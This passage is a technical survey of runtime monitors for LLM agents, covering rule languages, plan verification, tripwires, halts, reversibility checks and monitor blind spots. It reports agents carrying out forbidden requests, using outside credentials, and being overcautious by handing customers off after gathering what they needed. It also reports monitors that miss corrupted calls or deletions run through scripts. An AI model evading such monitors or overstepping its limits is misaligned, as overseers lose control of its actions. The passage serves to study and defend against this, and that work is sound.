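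Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. They gave an agent that writes and runs code 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the agent had not followed the instruction and its code lacked the requested flaw. Excluding those cases, the rules flagged 91% of the attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

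For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot carried out 79% of the instructions that would break or drop something and 69% of those that would damage property. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. The rules also slightly reduced the robot's success rate on safe tasks, from 58.62% to 54.26%. In the third test, a self-driving system obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law.

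The checks took very little time. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating its tests took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds. Rules that consult a person or a language model also have to wait for the answer.

The researchers wrote the rules behind these results for the same categories of risk that they tested. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that developers of such systems usually introduce each one with its own benchmark, which makes the systems hard to compare. A test by the developers of a rival system, Agent-C, has the opposite bias. They translated the rules of an online shop and an airline into AgentSpec, and between 65% and 86% of the runs followed all the rules.

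### Checking a call while the model generates it

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which uses this process. If the model generates a call that would break a rule, Agent-C returns to the start of the call and has the model generate a different one.

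Its conditions use five basic forms, in which P and Q are tools and φ and ψ are requirements on a call:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call of P satisfies φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | Some call of P satisfies φ |
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | Whenever a call of P satisfies φ, an earlier call of Q satisfies ψ |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | Whenever a call of P satisfies φ, a later call of Q satisfies ψ |
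| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | At some point a call of P satisfies φ, and a later call of Q satisfies ψ |

A rule about what must happen before a call can also depend on the earlier call's result and on the tools' current data. For example, the shop's agent may look up an order only if it has already searched for the customer by email or by name and postcode, the search found someone, and that person owns the order.

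A "Before" condition with *delete* and *compare* would have the same flaw as the short version of the deletion rule. To fix this, the developer would have to add a check on current data, such as a function that returns whether either server has changed since the comparison. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during the run, which isn't true of server A because the company's other programs can write to it.

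To check a proposed call, Agent-C translates the conditions Ψ and the trace τ, including the new call, into logical formulas. The solver Z3 then determines whether τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable, meaning that at least one continuation of the trace would satisfy all the conditions. If no continuation would, Agent-C rejects the call.

Suppose a condition requires the agent to close every file it opens. After the agent opens a file, the formula is satisfiable, because the agent can still close it. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace. No call can follow the marker, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable and the run ends with an error.

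When a model's token probabilities are available, Agent-C checks the type of each argument as the model produces it, for example that an amount is a number. If the type is wrong, the model regenerates only that argument. The solver checks the call once all its arguments are present. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities, so with those models Agent-C waits for the whole call and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error instead of running a call.

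Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The model succeeded on 42% of the shop tasks when it went back within the text, compared with 37% when it was prompted again, and it produced 40% fewer tokens when going back. Both methods prevented every violation.

The main tests used 115 tasks for the online shop and 50 for the airline. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of runs that followed all the rules, and the second is the percentage that also completed the task.

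| Model and domain | No monitor | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38 / 26 | 84 / 37 | 100 / 53 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35 / 17 | 79 / 39 | 100 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93 / 77 | – | 100 / 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70 / 42 | – | 100 / 44 |
| GPT-5, shop | 92 / 71 | – | 100 / 74 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71 / 38 | – | 100 / 43 |

The 100% figures follow from the design, because Agent-C refuses every call that breaks the rules the researchers used to judge the runs. The success rates are more informative. Compared with no monitor, they rose in every row, by a lot for the small open model and by two to five percentage points for the larger ones. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. The conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports lower overall success rates but similar gains,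 from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for each domain in which the customer wants something forbidden. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these runs without a monitor and in none of them with Agent-C. Agent-C makes the agent slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a monitor.

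### Verifying the plan before the run

AgentSpec and Agent-C check each call without reference to a plan, so a call can pass every check and still leave the agent unable to finish the task within the rules. *Soteria* (November 2026) adds a plan, which a program verifies before the agent uses any tool.

A language model drafts two kinds of conditions once for each domain, such as an airline, using the company's policy and the descriptions of its tools. People then check and complete them. A tool contract covers a single call, with a precondition on the inputs (for example, a payment must be positive) and a postcondition on the result (for example, the tool returns a confirmation number). Policy rules cover the whole trace. For example, before cancelling a reservation, the agent must check that none of its flights have been flown.

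For each task, a language model then writes a plan made of states, with at most one action for each transition between them. The database plan could look like this:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Back up A | Copy |
| Copy | Copy A to B | Compare |
| Compare | Compare A and B | Decide |
| Decide | – | Redirect if the servers match; otherwise Halted |
| Redirect | Direct traffic to B | Delete |
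| Delete | Delete A | Done |

Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software, verifies three properties of the plan. It uses Σ(s), the facts that must be true at each state *s*. These facts accumulate along the plan from the postconditions of earlier calls and the branches taken.

Every call must satisfy its tool's precondition. If the plan calls tool *a* from state *s* on a branch with condition *g*, Dafny must prove Σ(s) ∧ g → Pₐ, where Pₐ is *a*'s precondition.

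The **progress** check requires that the plan never get stuck. For a state with branch conditions g₁, …, gₙ, Dafny must prove Σ(s) → (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ), which means that at least one branch condition always holds. This proof would fail if the plan had no branch for a mismatch at the "Decide" state. The verifier also rejects plans with a state that no run can reach.

**Policy.** Every path must follow the policy rules. The deletion rule could be written for this purpose as:

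∀d: delete. ∃c: compare. c ≺ d ∧ c.result = match ∧ ∀w: write. (w ≺ c ∨ d ≺ w).

The symbol ≺ means "happens before". Every deletion must follow a successful comparison, with no write between the two. To check this, the verifier numbers the calls on each path and logs their inputs and results. In the database plan, the copy is call 2, the comparison is call 3 and the deletion is call 5, so the rule holds. If the planner had included the address correction just before the deletion, the verifier would have rejected the plan before the agent made the backup.

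The verifier also records which earlier results contributed to each value, so it can check, for example, that a refund amount comes from the customer's reservation. A made-up amount would break this rule even if it were plausible.

When a proof fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. It can build plans from ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures, each with its own contract, so the verifier doesn't have to examine their internal steps again. In a test on airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan length from 11 states to eight and raised the share of plans that passed verification from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

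The proofs depend on accurate tool contracts, and the verifier rejects plans with loops. A plan therefore cannot repeat the comparison until the servers match; the planner would have to write each additional attempt as separate states.

### What the monitor checks before and after each call

Even a correct proof covers only runs that follow the plan, and the language model carrying out the plan may deviate from it. Some rules may also remain unproved if the planner runs out of attempts. *Soteria* therefore runs a monitor alongside the agent.

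Before a call, the monitor checks the tool's precondition and then adds the call to the trace with a blank result. If the longer trace breaks a rule, the monitor blocks the call. After an allowed call runs, the monitor checks the postcondition, records the result and evaluates any rules that depend on it. When the task ends, it checks for required actions that the agent never took, such as reading a file back after writing it.

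The monitor has concrete values for everything in the trace, so it can check rules by looking through the recorded calls, without a solver. It checks only the rules that mention the proposed tool. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, the median step took about one second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because blocking a mistake early meant the agent didn't have to try to recover from it later.

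A failed precondition stops one call, but a failed postcondition ends the whole run. Suppose the contract for the copying tool guarantees that B will hold as many records as A, and the tool reports success after copying only 999,200 of 1,000,000. Dafny's proofs about every later step relied on that guarantee, so they no longer apply to this run, and nothing shows which of the tool's other guarantees are reliable. An ordinary error, such as a network timeout, doesn't end the run. The tool has not reported success, so the agent receives the error and can try again.

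A contract should therefore guarantee only what the tool always delivers. The comparison's contract should guarantee only a report of either a match or a mismatch, so that the plan can handle both. If it guaranteed a match, every mismatch would end the run.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses preconditions and postconditions, but it discards a bad result, leaves its record of trusted facts unchanged and lets the agent continue. This works well for a search that returns nonsense, but it is riskier for tools that change things. If the agent deletes a server and the system discards the result, the record would still list the server as present.

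### Strict and flexible execution

*Soteria* can treat the verified plan either as a set of permitted calls or as advice. In strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows from its current state, and only a fully verified plan can run. In flexible mode, the agent receives an updated flowchart of the remaining steps but may choose any call that does not break a contract or rule.

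In strict mode, the system would block any correction to the 12 misspelt addresses, because no state in the plan includes that action. The comparison would stay valid, so the deletion could go ahead with the addresses still misspelt. In flexible mode, the agent could correct the addresses, but the monitor would then block the deletion until another comparison had passed.

Strict mode can also block harmless requests. In one example, a customer wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. Once the plan has reached the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though the lookup changes nothing and breaks no rule. The researchers recommend strict mode for work where any departure from the plan is unacceptable.

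### What the verified plan adds

The researchers tested *Soteria* on 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 43 longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, which involve files, documents and a computer terminal. They compared it with an agent without a monitor and with three alternatives: AgentSpec, a language model that judged each call, and a monitor based on "behavioural contracts". The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule, first for the best of these four and then for Soteria.

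| Language model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 2 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 → 62 | 39 → 46 | 2 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 32 → 56 | 5 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 → 88 | 47 → 90 | 12 → 19 |

Soteria had no violations, which again follows from its design. With the other approaches, at least 7% of tasks had a violation in every combination. In eight of the 12 combinations, the agent completed at least as many tasks within the rules without a monitor as with any of the three alternative monitors. Refusing bad calls did little good there because the agent didn't find an acceptable way to finish.

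A plan can also help an agent that is too cautious. In the shop, Claude Opus 4.6 without a monitor often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. In one case, it made 11 lookups for a simple exchange and then gave up. It made the expected change in 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 100% when it had a plan that named the change.

The gains on Toolathlon come from a small number of tasks, since each task is 2.3% of the total. Part of the difference reflects the rules, which require the agent to look at a folder or file before writing and read the file back afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the tasks without a monitor when rule violations are ignored, compared with 19% with Soteria.

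To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success / violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success / violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% / 13 | 32% / 27 |
| Verification added | 46% / 10 | 32% / 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% / 12 | 38% / 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% / 0 | 62% / 0 |

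Verifying the plan made little difference when the agent could depart from it. The monitor produced the largest gain for both models. But the researchers did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, so these figures don't show how much of that gain depended on verification.

With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% over five runs and AgentSpec's 48.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Soteria had only three attempts at each plan here, instead of eight. AgentSpec still let through 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria let through none.

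Planning also costs money. For airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the average cost rose from 3 cents without a monitor to 12.5 cents, because the planner writes a new plan every time the customer replies. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97 to 43 cents. People spent a few hours per benchmark writing the rules, 98 in total. The researchers also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while reviewing the results, so the zero violations were measured against the corrected rules.

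### Rules for every task and conditions for one plan

The database plan has conditions of both kinds. The ban on outside credentials makes sense for any job the company gives an agent. The $200 limit, the six-hour deadline and the names of the two servers apply only to this move. The systems differ in which kind they enforce:

| System | For every task in a domain | For one task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Rules on events and actions | – |
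| Agent-C | Conditions on the order and content of calls | – |
| ToolGate | Tool contracts | – |
| Soteria, flexible | Policy rules and tool contracts | A plan, as advice |
| Soteria, strict | Policy rules and tool contracts, used to verify the plan | The plan's steps, enforced |

Someone could write the $200 limit as an AgentSpec rule but would have to remove it before the next job. In Soteria's flexible mode, the monitor enforces only the general rules, so it would also enforce the limit only if someone added it to those rules.

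Other systems generate the conditions separately for each task. The system in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) writes a policy for every request and checks each proposed action against it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of calls. In its example, a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent the user money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy instead requires the agent to read the list of transactions first, and permits a payment only to a sender on that list and only for the amount that person sent.

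A Sapien policy is a pattern that describes the permitted sequences. For the database move, it could be:

```
(backup || copy) . compare@c . redirect . delete(server=PREDICATE(matched))
```

The double bar allows the backup and the copy in either order, and each dot means "then". The variable *c* holds the comparison's result, and the function *matched* permits the deletion of A only if *c* is a match. The monitor allows a call if the trace, with that call added, is the beginning of a sequence that fits the pattern. This pattern, like Soteria's strict mode, would block the address corrections unless the pattern's author added a place for them.

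A language model writes each policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation alone. It never reads the emails, web pages or other material that the agent comes across, so an attacker cannot use them to change the policy. Tiffany and colleagues worked out which attacks each policy would allow if an attacker had full control of the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and 62–85% on another benchmark, Toolathlon. On Toolathlon, this was about twice as many as lists of permitted tools ruled out. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks stayed within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's.

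Tiffany and colleagues warn that a vague request leads to a broad policy that may permit harmful calls. The request "Move the customer records to a cheaper server", for example, doesn't mention a backup, a spending limit or a comparison. The policy's author would find all three in the approved plan and its six conditions.

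## Stopping, repairing or redirecting a run

When a condition fails, the monitor can do more than refuse the call. The right response depends on what failed and what state the run would be in if it stopped there.

| Response | Example from the database plan | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | Block the deletion of A while the comparison is out of date | An agent that can find another way forward |
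| Ask a person | Ask whether the run may spend more than $200 | Somebody to answer, and a state that can wait |
| Restore the condition | Compare the servers again | A known action that produces the condition |
| Replan | Move the records to server C after B breaks down | A planner, and approval of the new plan |
| Halt everything | Stop after a call presents an outside password | A safe place to stop |

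### Restoring the condition, repairing the plan or giving up

Reece and Tate, whose monitors guard the causal links in a plan, describe three responses for when an outside event undoes what a finished step achieved. The program executing the plan can run another action that restores the lost condition, ask the planner to repair the plan, or declare the whole task a failure, which frees resources for other tasks.

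Suppose somebody erases the backup while the agent is comparing the servers. Server A still exists, so the agent can satisfy the condition again by making another backup for $20. That brings the total to $115, which is within the $198 that regression allows at this point.

Restoring one condition can break another. If a disk fault damages the records on B, a new copy repairs them but makes the comparison out of date, so the agent has to pay $70 for the copy and $5 to compare again. Reece and Tate use the plan's other causal links as a list of what a local repair must preserve. If the repair would interfere with any of them, the planner has to work out the effect on the whole plan.

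If B breaks down completely, the agent needs a new plan. Many robots replan whenever an observation differs from what the plan predicted (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025, *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*). This keeps planning simple, because the planner works from a single assumed state of the world. But such a planner doesn't weigh how likely each outcome is, and it has no reason to include steps that only gather information. If copies to B keep failing because of a loose cable, it may keep retrying the copy without ever testing the connection. A new plan that uses C also hasn't been approved, since the person agreed only to B's price, and the old conditions still name B.

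Reece and Tate declare failure only when the step that needs the condition is due before the planner can produce a repair. The repair also takes time to run, so planning and running together must fit into the time left. Suppose the comparison finds 800 missing records five hours into the move. Copying everything again would take two hours and miss the six-hour deadline, but copying only the missing records might take ten minutes. If no repair fits, the approver may still prefer a later deadline to a failed move, since customers can read their records on A in the meantime.

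### When a tripwire should halt the run

A repair makes sense if the failure has an ordinary cause and the agent can be trusted to carry it out. An agent that uses an outside password puts both in doubt. If the monitor deleted the password from the agent's files and let the run continue, the condition would hold again. But nobody would know how the agent got the password or what else it had used it for, and the same agent would perform the remaining steps. A tripwire should therefore halt the run when the violation casts doubt on the agent, the monitor's records or the assumptions behind the plan. A full disk casts doubt on none of these, so it calls for a repair.

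The halt also has to work. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and set out what people reasonably expect of them:

- While the run waits for a person's approval, none of the actions under control takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never happens.
- A run that resumes after a pause performs each action at most once.
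- After the framework reports that it has cancelled or timed out a run, nothing further from that run takes effect.

None of the six frameworks met these expectations. In all five that can request approval before an action, the request paused only its own branch, and actions in parallel branches went ahead. Suppose the agent sends two calls together, one that needs approval and redirects customers from A to B, and one that deletes A. Without a further monitor, such a framework would delete A while the redirection awaited approval and customers were still using A, and rejecting the redirection would not restore A.

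In tests with real language models, this fault let an action through in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not appear in ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. Khan fixed the problem with a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. The program blocked all the violations found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write. It cannot stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

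### Halting halfway through a step

Even a halt that works as intended can do harm. Suppose step 4 of the database plan moves customers to B in groups, and a tripwire halts the run when half of them have moved. Everyone can still read their records, because the servers hold the same data. But customers cannot edit anything during the move, and a freeze meant to last a few hours lasts until somebody deals with the halted run. If a scheduled job lifts the freeze that evening, edits from the customers who have moved go to B, while the rest still go to A. By morning, neither server has all the edits, and somebody has to merge the records before the company can shut either server down.

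*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety test for agents, includes scenarios in which an outside signal interrupts work such as dispensing medication or running construction equipment. The agent passes if it only observes, pauses, holds or cancels waiting operations, saves its progress, reports, and waits for permission to resume. In the database plan, an agent that followed this rule would leave the customers split between the servers. Reuniting them takes one more change, which the approver should authorise in advance. A separate program should make that change, because the tripwire may have halted the run over doubts about the agent.

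A safe stopping point is a state in which the run can stay paused for as long as a person needs. Every step needs one that the run can reach from the middle of the step.

| Interrupted step | What the halt leaves behind | Way to a safe stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up A | Partial backup; customers on A | None needed |
| 2. Copy A to B | Partial copy; customers on A | None needed |
| 3. Compare | Unverified copy; customers on A | None needed |
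| 4. Direct traffic to B | Customers on both servers | Return everyone to A |
| 5. Delete A | A partly deleted; customers on B | Keep everyone on B |

At each of these points, all customers use one complete server, so a person can let them edit again. If they edit records on A, the copy on B becomes out of date, but the only extra work is to copy and compare the records again.

Undoing step 4 requires server A, so a monitor should check that A stays readable until the last customer has moved. Before step 4 begins, the company should also test the program that moves customers back.

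### Checks before a step that cannot be undone

Database engineers have long handled interrupted work with sagas. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into small ones and gives each a compensating operation that can undo its effects. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for repairing AI-generated workflows, compensates for a step only after dealing with every step that depends on it. To abandon the database move after step 4, the company would first return customers to A and then erase the copy on B. Erasing the copy first would leave customers using a server whose records were disappearing.

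No compensating operation fully reverses step 5, the deletion of A. The backup can only rebuild A as it was at the start of the move, without later corrections. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that for an irreversible step, the system should give the user a decision instead of a rollback. Here, that decision has to come before the deletion. While A exists, the company can still go back to it, and waiting costs only A's rent, so the most valuable checks belong just before the deletion. They could include a fresh comparison, a trial restoration of the backup, a few days of customers using B, and a person's approval.

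Before each tool call, software can check whether the call could be reversed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a handwritten list of the actions that undo or compensate for each tool's effects. It looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed call, scores each step from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. It refuses the call if no complete sequence exists or the score is below 0.80. In tests with six language models as airline, shop and telecom agents, this raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the strongest agents often did worse. One model's score on shop tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

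Such a rule would never let the agent delete A, even though the plan can't save money without deleting it. The rule should allow irreversible steps that serve the plan's purpose, but under stricter conditions.

Repeating a call can also have effects that are hard to undo. If a request to rent a server times out, the provider may still have received it, so a second request could rent a second server. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines a retry as safe only if there is evidence that the original call did not run, that running it twice has no further effect, or that the receiver discards duplicates. A retry may need new approval too. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a flight booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The monitor blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation.

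### Agents that repeat blocked calls

Refusing an action keeps the agent from doing harm but doesn't help it finish its task. *LEANGUARD* compared two kinds of refusal message, using five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. When the monitor reported only that a call had not run, the agents made 983 blocked calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they made 719. The number of refused actions that an agent later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48, which is still only about 9% of the actions refused.

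An explanation helps only if it is right. Anand and colleagues describe an airline task in which DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, blocked 50 calls in a row. It required the agent to get the user's confirmation first, even for lookups, though the manual required this only for certain changes. The agent repeated the same three calls until it reached its limit.

AgentSpec's rules led to a different failure on a flight task. They correctly blocked business-class bookings in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight.

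### How MENTOR finds a way forward

MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues published in October 2026, tracks both the calls that would break a rule and those that would bring the task closer to completion. It turns temporal-logic formulas, which language models have written from a company manual, into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent's moves are tool calls, and the results are the environment's moves because the agent cannot choose them. For example, a distance lookup may return 300 km, which rules out a flight, or 700 km, which doesn't.

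Each position in the game records what the rest of the run must still achieve or avoid. An obligation that has come into force and that the agent has not yet met is an open duty. A program works through the game once, before any task begins, and marks two kinds of calls at each position. Unsafe calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. Progressing calls help to fulfil an open duty. For a business trip, the marks look like this:

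| Position | Open duty | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Book the trip | Book a train; book a flight; finish | Check the distance |
| Distance is 700 km | Book the trip | Finish | Book a train; book a flight |
| Booking confirmed | None | – | Finish |

The agent may also make calls that are neither unsafe nor progressing, such as repeating the distance check. In the database plan, after the agent corrects the 12 addresses, deleting A would be unsafe, and comparing the servers would be progressing.

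The marks cover only the choice of tool. MENTOR checks the tool's arguments separately with its solver. If an argument breaks a rule, MENTOR suggests the same call with a permitted value, such as economy instead of business class.

MENTOR can refuse the call that ends a run while a duty is unfulfilled, but it cannot force the agent to fulfil that duty. In the main tests it stopped refusing after 25 calls, so an agent could still end the run with duties unfulfilled.

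### Advice as text or as altered probabilities

MENTOR can put its advice in the results of tool calls. After a blocked call, the agent receives the relevant sentence from the manual and a call to make instead. After an allowed call, it receives a reminder of any open duties and a suggested next step.

Some small models ignore this advice. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium, and the manual required it to check the food inventory before handing anything over. MENTOR blocked its attempt to give the patient milk and told it to check the inventory. The model tried to talk to the head doctor, then tried to give the milk again, and never checked the inventory.

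If the model's token probabilities are available, MENTOR can change them while the model writes a call. For a possible next token τ with probability p(τ), the new value before rescaling is:

- 0 if τ can only lead to an unsafe call;
- p(τ) + ηb if τ continues a progressing call;
- p(τ) otherwise.

The experiments used η = 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent doesn't choose the progressing call. Suppose the model gives 50% to an unsafe call, 40% to a harmless one and 10% to a progressing one, and each starts with a different token. Their values become 0, 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. If the agent chooses the harmless call and the model's own probabilities stay the same, b rises to 2 and the progressing call's value rises to 1.1 out of a total of 1.5, or 73%.

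With this method, Llama 3.1 checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient. Because MENTOR restricts each argument separately, two acceptable values can form a forbidden combination, so MENTOR still checks the finished call.

### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times. Their main measure, Pass^5, is the percentage of tasks on which all five runs succeed. The table gives Pass^5 for agents without a monitor, with AgentSpec and with MENTOR's text advice. The AgentSpec figure is the better result from the two sets of rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote.

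| Domain | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT operations | 0 / 5 / 26 | 28 / 26 / 58 | 60 / 77 / 70 | 56 / 63 / 70 |
| Treating patients in a game | 8 / 3 / 15 | 44 / 41 / 69 | 54 / 51 / 62 | 44 / 41 / 56 |
| Online shop | 4 / 8 / 19 | 15 / 33 / 31 | 33 / 38 / 40 | 15 / 25 / 25 |
| Airline | 33 / 35 / 40 | 30 / 35 / 55 | 47 / 42 / 57 | 42 / 45 / 60 |

MENTOR improved on the unmonitored agent in every combination. The standard errors are mostly six to eight percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

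The tests also included Progent, in which a language model writes and revises rules during the run and a program checks calls against them. On the full set of IT tasks, Gemma 4's Pass^5 was 51% without a monitor, 28% with DynaGuard, 47% with Progent, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR's text advice. Across the four domains and four models, DynaGuard lowered the average success rate of a single run from 46% without a monitor to 36%. The average was also 46% with Progent, just over 50% with AgentSpec and 65% with MENTOR.

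Two commercial models gained from the text advice too, though not equally:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| IT operations | 62 → 77 | 64 → 72 |
| Treating patients in a game | 49 → 63 | 58 → 72 |
| Online shop | 21 → 40 | 23 → 26 |
| Airline | 34 → 61 | 55 → 64 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's three-point gain on shop tasks is well within the margin of error. On airline tasks, MENTOR made it more consistent, but its success rate in single runs stayed at 67%. All the agents tested were small or inexpensive models, and a leading model may need less guidance.

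### Predicting a violation

MENTOR intervenes when the agent proposes a bad call. Some conditions, such as the six-hour deadline, can fail without a bad call, so a monitor has to act early enough to prevent the failure. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a run will stay safe and intervenes when that chance becomes too low.

Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

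1. Choose the facts that matter for the rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. Record runs of the robot and count how often each state follows each other state.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.
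4. During a new run, find the current state and calculate the probability of never reaching the unsafe state from there.

If state *i* occurred nᵢ times and state *j* followed it nᵢⱼ times, the estimated probability of moving from *i* to *j* is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of states that can follow *i*. Adding 1 keeps the model from treating a possible move as impossible because it never occurred in the recorded runs. Moves that really are impossible, such as undoing a collision, keep a probability of zero.

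The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, so a higher threshold makes it stricter. In the database plan, suppose the copy has timed out once by the third hour. If 80% of earlier runs in this state went on to pass the comparison, and 75% of those then met the deadline, the probability of staying safe is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. With θ = 0.7, the monitor would call a person three hours before the deadline.

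Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving system, which does not use a language model. The table shows how early, on average, the method warned of a violation in three of the seven scenarios, and the share of safe runs that caused a false alarm.

| Threshold θ | Collision on a left turn | Running a red light | Another collision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 s | 0.01 s | 12.57 s | 0% |
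| 0.5 | 1.76 s | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 23.87 s | 15.15 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation, but sometimes only a hundredth of a second before, which is too short to act on. The threshold that gave the longest warnings also raised an alarm in every safe run. In a few other scenarios, changing the threshold made no difference, and in one of these ProbGuard warned 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms.

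When ProbGuard monitored a household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, ProbGuard's response to a warning mattered as much as the threshold for issuing one. ProbGuard could either end the task or add the warning to the model's instructions and let the model reconsider.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| End the task | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
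| End the task | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| End the task | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| End the task | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the model at the strictest threshold was safer and more productive than ending tasks at a threshold of 0.5. A predicted violation is weaker evidence than an actual one, so it suits a response that does little harm if the prediction is wrong. In the database plan, that could mean alerting a person or holding back the deletion while the other steps continue. Ending the task remains the safer choice where any unsafe run would be unacceptable, but it loses most of the work.

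The estimates rest on little data. Wang, Wei and colleagues recorded 30 runs for each scenario or task. To formally guarantee that the estimate is within ten percentage points of the true value, they would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household robot. More runs would not help if the states left out something important. If the states for the database move recorded the agent's progress but not the free space on B, a run about to fill the disk would get the same estimate as one with plenty of room.

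## What the monitor can see, and how often it is wrong

A monitor does not check the servers themselves. It checks a record, which consists of the trace and any measurements that other software supplies, and a mistake in the record can lead to a wrong verdict. In the database move, this could happen in several ways:

| Fault in the record | Example | Effect on the deletion of A |
|---|---|---|
| A change leaves no entry | Another program writes to A after the comparison | The monitor allows it wrongly |
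| An approval is missing | A manager gives a required approval by phone | The monitor blocks it wrongly |
| A call is in the wrong category | The agent deletes A through a script, which the monitor lists as "run a program" | The monitor allows it wrongly |
| A label for free text is wrong | The tool answers "match, except for 800 records" and a language model labels this a match | The monitor allows it wrongly |

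Even an accurate record may show nothing unusual. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor on 374 runs that each contained a deliberately corrupted but well-formed tool call. The monitor's first layer of checks raised an alarm in 3.2% of these runs and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the corruption. The corrupted calls ran normally, so the corruption produced nothing for the monitor to flag.

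### Changes between the check and the action

A record can become outdated moments after the monitor reads it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. They inserted a change after the agent read the data but before it acted. Some changes, such as withdrawing an approval, made the action unsafe, while others, such as updating an audit note, were harmless.

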